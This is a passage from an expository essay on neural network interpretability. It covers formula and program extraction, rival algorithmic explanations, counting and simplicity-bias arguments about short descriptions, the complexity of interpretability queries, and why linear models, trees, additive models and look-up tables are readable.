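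These benchmarks test how well a method finds a short formula when one exists, because their designers generated the data from short formulas. They show little about how many functions learned from hospital records or text have a short formula. In five of *MorphingNet*'s eight misses, the final formula contained a tanh, which levels off, where the true formula had an exponential, which keeps growing. The errors on test data were at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. These formulas are accurate enough on the tested range for almost any choice of ε, but they could be badly wrong far outside it.

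A search may fail to find a formula even when one exists. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared several network designs for finding formulas. One design recovered two target formulas in every run and three others in none. A second design could express strictly fewer formulas than the first, yet it recovered one of the three that the first had missed 99.6% of the time.

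An extracted equation may also serve more as a replacement for the network than as a description of it. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) treats the equation as a simplifying projection of what the network learned and simulates it to see how well it does, but does not claim that the network is interpretable. A scientist who then uses the equation no longer needs to understand the network, but someone who keeps using the network has to check the equation against it.

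### Extracting programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, a method that automatically turns recurrent networks into code. These networks read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data, then rewrites its weights in a simpler equivalent form. It groups the hidden states into clusters, which reduces the network to a table giving the next state for each combination of state and input. Finally, it looks for short formulas that reproduce the table and prints them as Python.

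For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to store two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program takes the old carry and the two input digits. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. This is the carrying method children learn, applied in base 2. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

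MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS failed on the running maximum of a list, though that function takes only a few words to state. The method assumes that a network's hidden states fall into neat clusters, so it fails when they are noisy or when the network stores information in continuous quantities.

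Length is a poor guide to whether people can follow an account of a computation. For example, two programs derived from a network that sums the last five numbers each have five variables and about fourteen lines. In one, the variables hold the last five inputs and the output is their total. In the other, which MIPS produced without first simplifying the weights, the variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, the updates include steps such as −b + c + 190, and the output is 483 − d. Both programs compute the same function, but hardly anyone would learn from the second that it adds up five numbers.

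Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended program extraction to transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They used a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions in a text and averaging over them. They proved that, under an assumption about how the network rescales its activations, a transformer has an exactly equivalent program in this language. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact program had 16,201,616 lines, too many for a person to read. They then deleted every part that made little difference to the output, which left three lines that count how often each character occurs and give the highest score to the most common.

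Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They found successful programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) with the same property. They found none for the six tasks and languages where the networks did not generalise to longer inputs, which they take as a sign that those networks run no short program. That may be right, but the method can fail for other reasons. It worked on networks that track brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep. It failed on the network for three deep because the assumption about rescaling did not hold, though that network probably has a short description like the others.

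The 90% threshold is also lenient. A program that disagrees with the network on one input in ten may still be a good guide to the network's behaviour, but only if the reader knows which inputs those are.

Recovering a program from a network is much easier when someone wrote the network as a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout, without training the networks. AI agents then translated these networks into Python that matched them in every tested game state, including their mistakes. The two networks that played well used only 4% and 6% of their weights, mostly large values, whereas a network trained in the usual way used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. The result is therefore weak evidence about trained networks, but it does illustrate how the accuracy of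 a translation can depend on the input distribution. The Python for the network written by the model Astra matched even on boards that can never occur in play, while the network written by the model Opus 5.5 could be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur in a real game.

### Clocks and pizzas

Stating the function does not specify how the network computes it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers to add modulo 59. One used the method from the worked example above, which they call the Clock. The other, whose simplified attention mechanism made multiplication difficult, used a method they call the Pizza.

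Both begin by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. By another trigonometric identity, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The part in brackets points in a direction given by half of a + b, so the network can find the answer by working out which "slice" of the circle the midpoint lies in. The factor in front is the distance from the centre, with a sign that can put the midpoint on the opposite side. Doubling the angle removes that ambiguity. The scores are

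Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm is less reliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

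Zhong and colleagues identified the Pizza partly by fitting both formulas to the network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, which affects the score in the Pizza but not, in theory, in the Clock.

Whether the two networks in this case compute the same function depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the answer, both compute "a plus b modulo 59", and the case is an example of one function with two algorithms, as it is often cited. If the output is the list of scores, the networks compute different functions, and someone could tell them apart by their scores without looking at the weights.

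Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the candidate common to all the groups.

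### Testing whether a network follows a stated algorithm

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. Articulable computation requires only behavioural faithfulness. Researchers usually test explanatory faithfulness with interchange interventions.

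Suppose a network receives four objects and outputs whether two comparisons have the same result, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). A researcher suspects that it first computes whether x₁ = x₂, stores the result, and then compares it with the result for the other pair. In the base input (A, A, B, C), only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In a second input, (D, E, F, F), the left pair doesn't match. If the researcher runs the hypothesized algorithm on the base input but replaces the left pair's result with the one from the second input, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher then does the same to the network by copying the activations thought to store the left comparison from its run on the second input into its run on the base input. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the hypothesis has passed one test. The interchange intervention accuracy is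 the share of such tests that it passes.

In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. This test is much stricter than comparing outputs, so one might expect only one algorithm to pass.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To look for explanations, they listed the circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate and found 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search,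 they looked for places in the network where either of just two candidate algorithms would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159, including some for both algorithms.

Most of these accounts are incompatible because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but not to one.

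Part of this may be less troubling than it sounds. A network with spare capacity might contain several parts that can each compute XOR, so several accounts could each be true of some part. The circuit counts also depend on a fairly weak test, because a part that computes XOR when cut out of the network doesn't necessarily drive the whole network's output. But this reply doesn't work for the 159 placements, which passed the interchange test perfectly.

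Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem. The map between activations and variables can be simple, as when one unit stores one variable, or very complicated. They proved that, with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that in every layer some pattern of activations leads to each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select new activations that produce that result. The algorithm can therefore pass the test because the map computes it, even if the network does not.

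The theorem only proves that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map might amount to extreme overfitting. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With a neural network as the map, an algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples in untrained language models, which can't do the task. With a linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

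One response is to allow only linear maps. This makes the test somewhat more informative, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Complicated maps let a researcher confirm almost any hypothesis, but ruling them out might mean missing what the network does.

### Choosing between rival accounts

Some of the rival accounts may be the same account in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They check whether the internal activations of one network's variants are as similar to the other network's activations as to those of their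 own network, up to a linear transformation. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

One test of the method used networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. It covered six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01. Another test compared two families of language models on the task of naming the recipient. Models from the same family scored 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while models from different families scored 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

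This method is a promising way to reduce thousands of accounts to a few classes, although Sun and Toneva have not applied it to the XOR networks. Unusually, it compares algorithms without stating them. It therefore can't make a function articulable by itself, but it might let someone who has stated a small network's algorithm apply that statement to a large one. It relies on linear similarity, so it depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

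Another approach is to prefer the better explanation, as scientists do. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a dispute in which two teams studied the same network and published contradictory mechanisms. They list virtues from the philosophy of science that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. These include fruitfulness, which is success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and unification, which is explaining many things with the same parts. They rate current work on circuits as poor on both.

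A third virtue is that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define this as a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity,

so that any small edit makes the explanation less accurate or more complicated without enough compensation. "The network adds modulo 113" is hard to vary in this sense. Adding "except that 5 + 7 gives 40" makes the account longer and also wrong. An account with a long list of exceptions is easier to vary, because its author can keep adding to the list whenever a prediction fails.

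Simplicity is the virtue people mention most often, and it can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of things an explanation refers to, its description length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field has not agreed on one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. They also consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict and control the network. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different things but make the same predictions.

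### What the rivalry means for the function

Most of these problems concern the algorithm a model follows rather than the function it computes. All 45,702 accounts of the XOR network imply that it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, so a person who believes any of them understands the function, just as 2(x + 3) and 2x + 6 describe the same function with different steps. The result of Sutter and colleagues doesn't undermine understanding of the function either. A complicated map can make an untrained language model appear to follow an algorithm for naming the recipient, but the model still doesn't name the recipient, and anyone who compares its outputs with the algorithm's will notice.

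The choice between equivalent statements still matters to the reader, as the two programs for summing five numbers show. Preferring the simpler one is easier to defend here, because the aim is to find the statement people can use best, so nobody has to argue that simpler statements are more likely to be true.

Rival accounts of the function are a problem when they agree on the tested inputs and disagree elsewhere, like the formulas with a tanh and an exponential. For addition modulo 113, a researcher can check all 12,769 pairs, so evidence about the algorithm could not improve the statement of which answer the network gives. Most models have far too many possible inputs to check. Knowing the algorithm is then one of the few reasons to expect the stated function to hold on untested inputs, and it is a weaker reason if many incompatible algorithms fit the same evidence. The proof by Michaud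 and colleagues covers binary numbers of any length, but it applies to the extracted program, and they tested the network itself on short lists. Whether the network would still add correctly after a thousand digits depends on whether its hidden state stores just a digit and a carry, and stays close to those four clusters throughout.

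## Which functions have a statement short enough to follow

Most of the networks that researchers have turned into equations or programs had learned tasks that people could already state in one line, such as addition modulo 113. A network that recognises objects or writes text may compute a function with no short statement, or with one that nobody can find.

### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that such networks probably have no short statement. Their first premise is that meaningful understanding needs a compact description. They base this partly on the impressions of people who build networks, and partly on what a compact description lets people do. For example, someone who understands a page of training code can alter it to build a different system. They qualify the premise with "at least so far",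 because people might one day learn to reason about systems that have no compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording's second premise is that nobody can compress an object-recognition network enough for people to understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for Go, and whichever few rules a player picks first, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. In the compression attempts that they knew of, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, still needed about 100,000 parameters, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation. They think this is because the world is full of peculiarities. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could work out these facts from a simpler principle,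 and people know such facts about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?", Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the code that trains a network, which can be under 100 lines long, is far easier to understand than the trained weights. By analogy, they suggest that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, but a person can understand how a network was trained without understanding the function it computes. The code, the training images and the random numbers drawn during training together determine that function, so in a sense they describe it exactly. But the images make up nearly all the length of this description, and nobody can use it to tell how the network will classify a new photograph without doing the training.

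The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because the figure of 100,000 parameters shows how far some methods had got by 2019, not a limit on all methods. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a language in which a trained network has a compact description, much as physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule. They argue, however, that molecules are interchangeable and retain little of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. That is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't prove that no short description exists.

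### Counting the short descriptions

We can prove by counting that most functions have no short description in any given language. A description's length is the number of bits needed to write it in that language. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A function with these inputs can output yes or no for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions.

Now suppose that an account may be at most 500 bits long, which is about 62 characters of ordinary text. The number of strings of at most 500 bits is

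1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1.

Each string can describe at most one function, so at most one function in 2⁵²³ has a description this short.

Letting a description be wrong on 10% of inputs helps little. Each description then counts as correct for every function that differs from it on at most 102 of the 1,024 input combinations, and there are fewer than 2⁴⁷⁵ such functions. All the descriptions together cover fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ × 2⁴⁷⁵ = 2⁹⁷⁶ functions, which is less than one in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) of all possible functions on these inputs.

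Changing the language changes which functions have short descriptions, but it can't increase their number. For example, discrete logarithms simplify the description of a network that multiplies. A researcher could invent a language in which a single letter stands for the function of a particular network, but the reader would then need a dictionary that spells the function out.

Allowing longer descriptions also helps only when the function has few inputs. Every function of ten inputs fits in a table of 1,024 bits, but a table for 30 inputs takes over a billion bits. If the reader will accept a million bits, about as much as a short book, less than one in 2 to the power of a billion of the 30-input functions has a short enough description.

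### Why trained functions are unusual

Training does not pick a function uniformly at random from all the possible ones. Even a network with random weights strongly favours some functions over others. Consider a single unit with ten inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten are negative with probability 1/1,024, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. A uniformly random choice among all functions of ten such inputs would pick this one with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

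*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that larger networks have a similar bias. If P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is a measure of the function's complexity, the claim is that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f and a is positive. The most probable functions are therefore simple ones. True complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, is uncomputable, so researchers use approximations. One is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures roughly how many new patterns turn up as one reads down the column of outputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews experiments in which randomly sampled networks had an exponential bias towards functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, to a first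 approximation whatever distribution the weights came from. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies a related bias towards functions that give the same output for most inputs.

This is a good reply to the claim that the count rules out short statements for trained networks, but a weaker reason to expect one. The experiments used random weights and functions of yes-or-no inputs, and a function can be simple by this measure because it gives nearly the same output for every input, which makes it of little use. A trained network also has to fit its data. A bias towards simplicity may favour the simplest function that fits, but if the function has to give a million people's phone numbers correctly, even the simplest one needs a very long statement.

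### Stored facts

Language models store a great deal of this kind of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much by training small models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text that a model reads, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the sequences with the trained model's help, and counted this reduction as memorised information. As they added more sequences, the reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences.

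At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. This extrapolates from models with at most about 20 million parameters, which were trained on random data. It is also an estimate of the most a model can memorise, and a model that learns from ordinary text may memorise less. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then memorised less as they began to learn reusable patterns.

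The figure also depends on the experiment. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits per parameter when its models memorised random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for made-up facts. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold 800 megabytes, far more than anyone could follow.

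A description of a function can be short if it refers to facts without listing them. "It gives the capital of the country" is a complete description for a reader who knows the capitals or can look them up in an atlas. This works when the model gets the capitals right. If it gets some wrong in no particular pattern, the description has to list the mistakes or leave them out and be less accurate. Surprise accounting makes this trade-off explicit by scoring a description on its length plus whatever it fails to explain.

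A function is likely to have a short statement if the task has a short rule, or if the function mostly reproduces facts its readers already have. It also helps if readers only want to know something coarse about the output, such as which language a reply will be in. The function that gives a large language model's exact probabilities for the next word meets none of these conditions.

### Short statements that take too long to use

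Go is a slightly awkward example for Lillicrap and Kording, because perfect play does have a short description: looking at every continuation and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. That procedure fits in a few lines of code, but no computer could finish running it, let alone a person.

A function can also have a short statement that no one can find. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description for every function, so failing to find a short statement is only weak evidence that none exists.

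Even a full and fairly short account can leave simple questions about the function hard to answer. Computer scientists study such difficulties by asking how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. They usually call an algorithm efficient if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm, and NP is the class for which a proposed solution can be checked efficiently. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.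 Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means no such algorithm exists.

### Questions about trees, linear models and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues use this theory to compare kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They define one kind as more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if a computer can answer that question more easily for models of the first kind.

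Suppose a bank approves a loan if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5, and an applicant with inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 7. Changing one input is enough to reverse the decision, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 4. It takes two inputs to guarantee approval whatever the others are, because x₁ and x₂ together contribute 5 and no single input does. With a linear model, people can find the fewest inputs needed to reverse or guarantee a decision by ranking the inputs by how much they contribute.

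They could also ask how many of the 16 possible applicants the bank would approve. The answer is 7, but finding it means counting combinations of weights, and there is no similar shortcut. With 50 inputs, there are over 10¹⁵ possible applicants.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the output | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
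| Whether given inputs guarantee the output | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Fewest inputs that guarantee the output | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of inputs with the output "yes" | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but someone can efficiently check a "no" answer rather than a "yes". #P-complete problems require counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

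Networks are the hardest case because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, computes "x₁ and x₂", and one that outputs 1 − x computes "not x". An engineer can combine such units to build a network for any formula. Finding out whether that network ever outputs 1 then means finding out whether any inputs make the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. If such a network decided loan applications, someone could have its complete formula on one page and still not know whether it would ever approve one.

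The comparison between trees and linear models is less clear, because each is easier for some questions. Linear models do badly only on counting, and Barceló and colleagues show that even there a computer can efficiently estimate the number as closely as anyone likes, or count exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Neither can be done efficiently for networks under the usual assumptions. They also find that deeper networks can be harder to question than shallow ones. Networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable, in their sense, than networks with 36, given limits on the weights' precision and a further assumption about complexity classes.

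They don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability, and it leaves out a lot. It measures computers' time, not people's understanding, so a linear model with a million inputs still counts as easy. The results are also about the worst cases in each class, and a particular network may be much easier. Three of the four questions are about a single input, although the last becomes a question about the whole function when, as here, no inputs are fixed in advance. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to other questions about whole models.

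### How hard it is to find an account

Before writing an account of a network, people often look for the part that produces its output. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard this search is. They ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. It remains intractable for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

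An easier task is to find a circuit that works on one input and includes at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular method of automated circuit discovery works much like this, which may be why it often finds circuits that are larger than necessary or match the network only on the tested inputs. No one yet knows whether there is an efficient way to find such a circuit when it must work on all inputs.

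A search can succeed even when the problem is hard in the worst case. Researchers can translate the single-input versions of several of these problems into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but others have extracted short programs from small networks, which suggests some networks do have such a structure.

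### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

All these results depend on unproved assumptions, and AI systems refuted several well-known ones in 2026. One was the exponential time hypothesis about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In October, OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

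The results for trees, linear models and networks do not rely on that hypothesis. Most need only P ≠ NP, a weaker claim, because an algorithm can run in less than 2^(cn) time and still be far from efficient. P ≠ NP remained unproved in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes lowering his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart. Some comparisons need stronger assumptions, such as that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP or, for the result about depth, that a certain series of complexity classes never collapses. Each of these would imply P ≠ NP, so they are also unproved. The new algorithms do not refute them.

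The refutation matters more for Adolfi and colleagues' claim that shallow networks are no easier. The claim rests on a class of problems called W[1], which researchers believe stay hard even when some quantity, such as the number of layers, is small. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis had implied that finding k mutual friends, a standard W[1] problem, can't be done much faster than by checking every group of k people. The refutation removes that argument for the problem being hard, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy.

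The new algorithms make no difference in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer's memory. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof that P = NP might not yield a usable method. If it did, short accounts could become much easier to find and to question. The counting argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone can compute.

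## Reading the parameters of linear models, trees and additive models

For some kinds of model, people can read much of the function's behaviour from the trained parameters, so they don't have to search for a short account of it. Such models have describable parameter structure. Let θ be the parameters and f_θ the function they determine. A model meets this criterion to the extent that a person can understand some description of θ and work out from it true statements about f_θ on the input distribution, without computing outputs one by one.

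A description of the function doesn't have to list the parameters. If someone knows only that a linear model has 4,000 inputs and that all its weights are positive, they can say that raising any input will raise the output, although they could not write out the whole computation.

Räz examines four families of model that researchers generally consider readable, and asks what makes each of them so.

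### Linear models and decision trees

A linear model with n inputs has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ.

As in the flat-price model, each weight in a linear model is the constant effect of raising its input by one unit, so the function responds to a given change in its inputs the same way everywhere. With two inputs, the graph is a plane, which people can also picture.

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions R₁, …, Rₘ and gives a constant output in each:

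f(x) = c₁·I(x ∈ R₁) + … + cₘ·I(x ∈ Rₘ).

Here I(x ∈ R) is 1 if x lies in the region R and 0 otherwise. Every x lies in exactly one region, so the sum equals that region's constant. The training algorithm tries each input variable and each possible threshold, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this inside each part. It then prunes the tree, which makes it smaller but somewhat less accurate on the training data.

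A tree that predicts flat prices might first test whether the area is over 60 square metres. If not, it outputs 160,000. If so, it checks whether the flat is over 30 years old, and outputs 240,000 if it is and 280,000 if it isn't. A reader can see from these two thresholds and three constants that age doesn't affect the predicted price of a small flat, and that new flats of 61 and 200 square metres have the same predicted price.

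Nobody can infer from the price a tree predicts for small flats how it treats large ones. The reader has to start with the whole partition and work down to the constants, whereas the reader of a linear model can start with one weight and build up. Räz concludes that people grasp linear models through the form of the function and trees through the form of the partition. No mathematical property of the function seems to cover both. Linear functions are continuous and smooth, and they never rise with an input in one place and fall with it in another, but a small tree may lack all of these properties. The only functions that both families can compute are constants.

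A tree is readable partly because its algorithm makes regions that can each be described briefly by the answers that lead to them. An arbitrary set of rectangles covering the same input space might be much harder to describe. The diagram also works for any number of input variables, because the reader can ignore those on which the tree never splits. A small tree can therefore be readable even if the dataset has thousands of columns, and so can a linear model in which most weights are zero.

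### Additive models and MARS

Linear models and trees are both rather rigid. The value of a flat might rise steeply with area at first and then level off. A generalized additive model can represent this, because it replaces each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

The usual algorithm adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until they stop changing. The effect of changing the area still doesn't depend on the age, so a person can plot and study each curve separately.

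People read an additive model by looking at its curves and rarely at its individual parameters. A curve may be the sum of hundreds of small pieces that mean little on their own. The model still meets the criterion because its parameters together form a shape that a person can describe and that shows what the function does.

Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, keep the curves simpler but allow interactions. They consist of hinge functions such as (X − t)₊, which equals X − t when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its mirror image (t − X)₊. The model is a weighted sum of terms h₁, …, h_M, each of which is a hinge or a product of hinges:

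f(X) = β₀ + β₁h₁(X) + … + β_M h_M(X).

In the order in which the algorithm adds the terms, this sum is hard to read. But people can regroup it by the number of inputs in each term:

f(X) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) + …

The reader can then see which inputs act alone, which act in pairs, and so on. For example, a MARS model of flat prices with area A and age B might be

f = 200,000 + 3,000(A − 50)₊ − 2,000(50 − A)₊ − 10(A − 50)₊(B − 30)₊.

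A 40-year-old flat of 70 square metres gets 200,000 + 60,000 − 10 × 20 × 10 = 258,000. Age matters only for flats larger than 50 square metres and older than 30 years. For those flats, each year past 30 subtracts 10 for every square metre above 50.

Räz sees MARS as a weak unification of the two ways of reading. The hinges break up the range of inputs, as a tree does, and people read the regrouped sum like a linear model. The algorithm's pruning step penalises both extra variables and extra splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other, so the choice is practical.

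These families also show why Räz doubts that interpretability has a single scale. It varies along four dimensions: number of inputs, model size, non-linearity and interactions. Ruling out interactions among more than two inputs because nobody can plot them would exclude some models that are easy to read. Most people can easily follow a tree that splits on five different inputs in turn, even though it contains a five-way interaction. Neither additive models nor MARS is plainly easier to read than the other, because additive models allow almost any curve but forbid interactions, while MARS allows interactions between simple curves.

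### Parameters that are the function's own outputs

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) describes models whose parameters have an even more direct meaning. The parameters of an interpolated look-up table are the function's outputs at the points of a regular grid. The model computes the outputs in between as weighted averages, giving closer grid points more weight.

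Suppose there are two inputs between 0 and 1, and the grid consists of the four corners. The parameters might be f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 0.4 and f(1, 1) = 0.4. At the centre, the output is the average of these four values, 0.45. A reader can see directly from the parameters that raising the second input from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 to the output if the first input is 0, and subtracts 0.6 if it is 1.

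An engineer could write the same function as

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.4x₂ − x₁x₂.

The coefficient 0.4 is now the effect of x₂ only when x₁ = 0, although it looks like the effect for every x₁. So whether people can read a model's parameters depends partly on how someone writes the model down, not just on the function it computes. Gupta and colleagues prefer the grid for this kind of reason. The grid makes it easier to check whether the output ever falls as an input rises, and people can compare a model before and after retraining by looking at which entries have changed.

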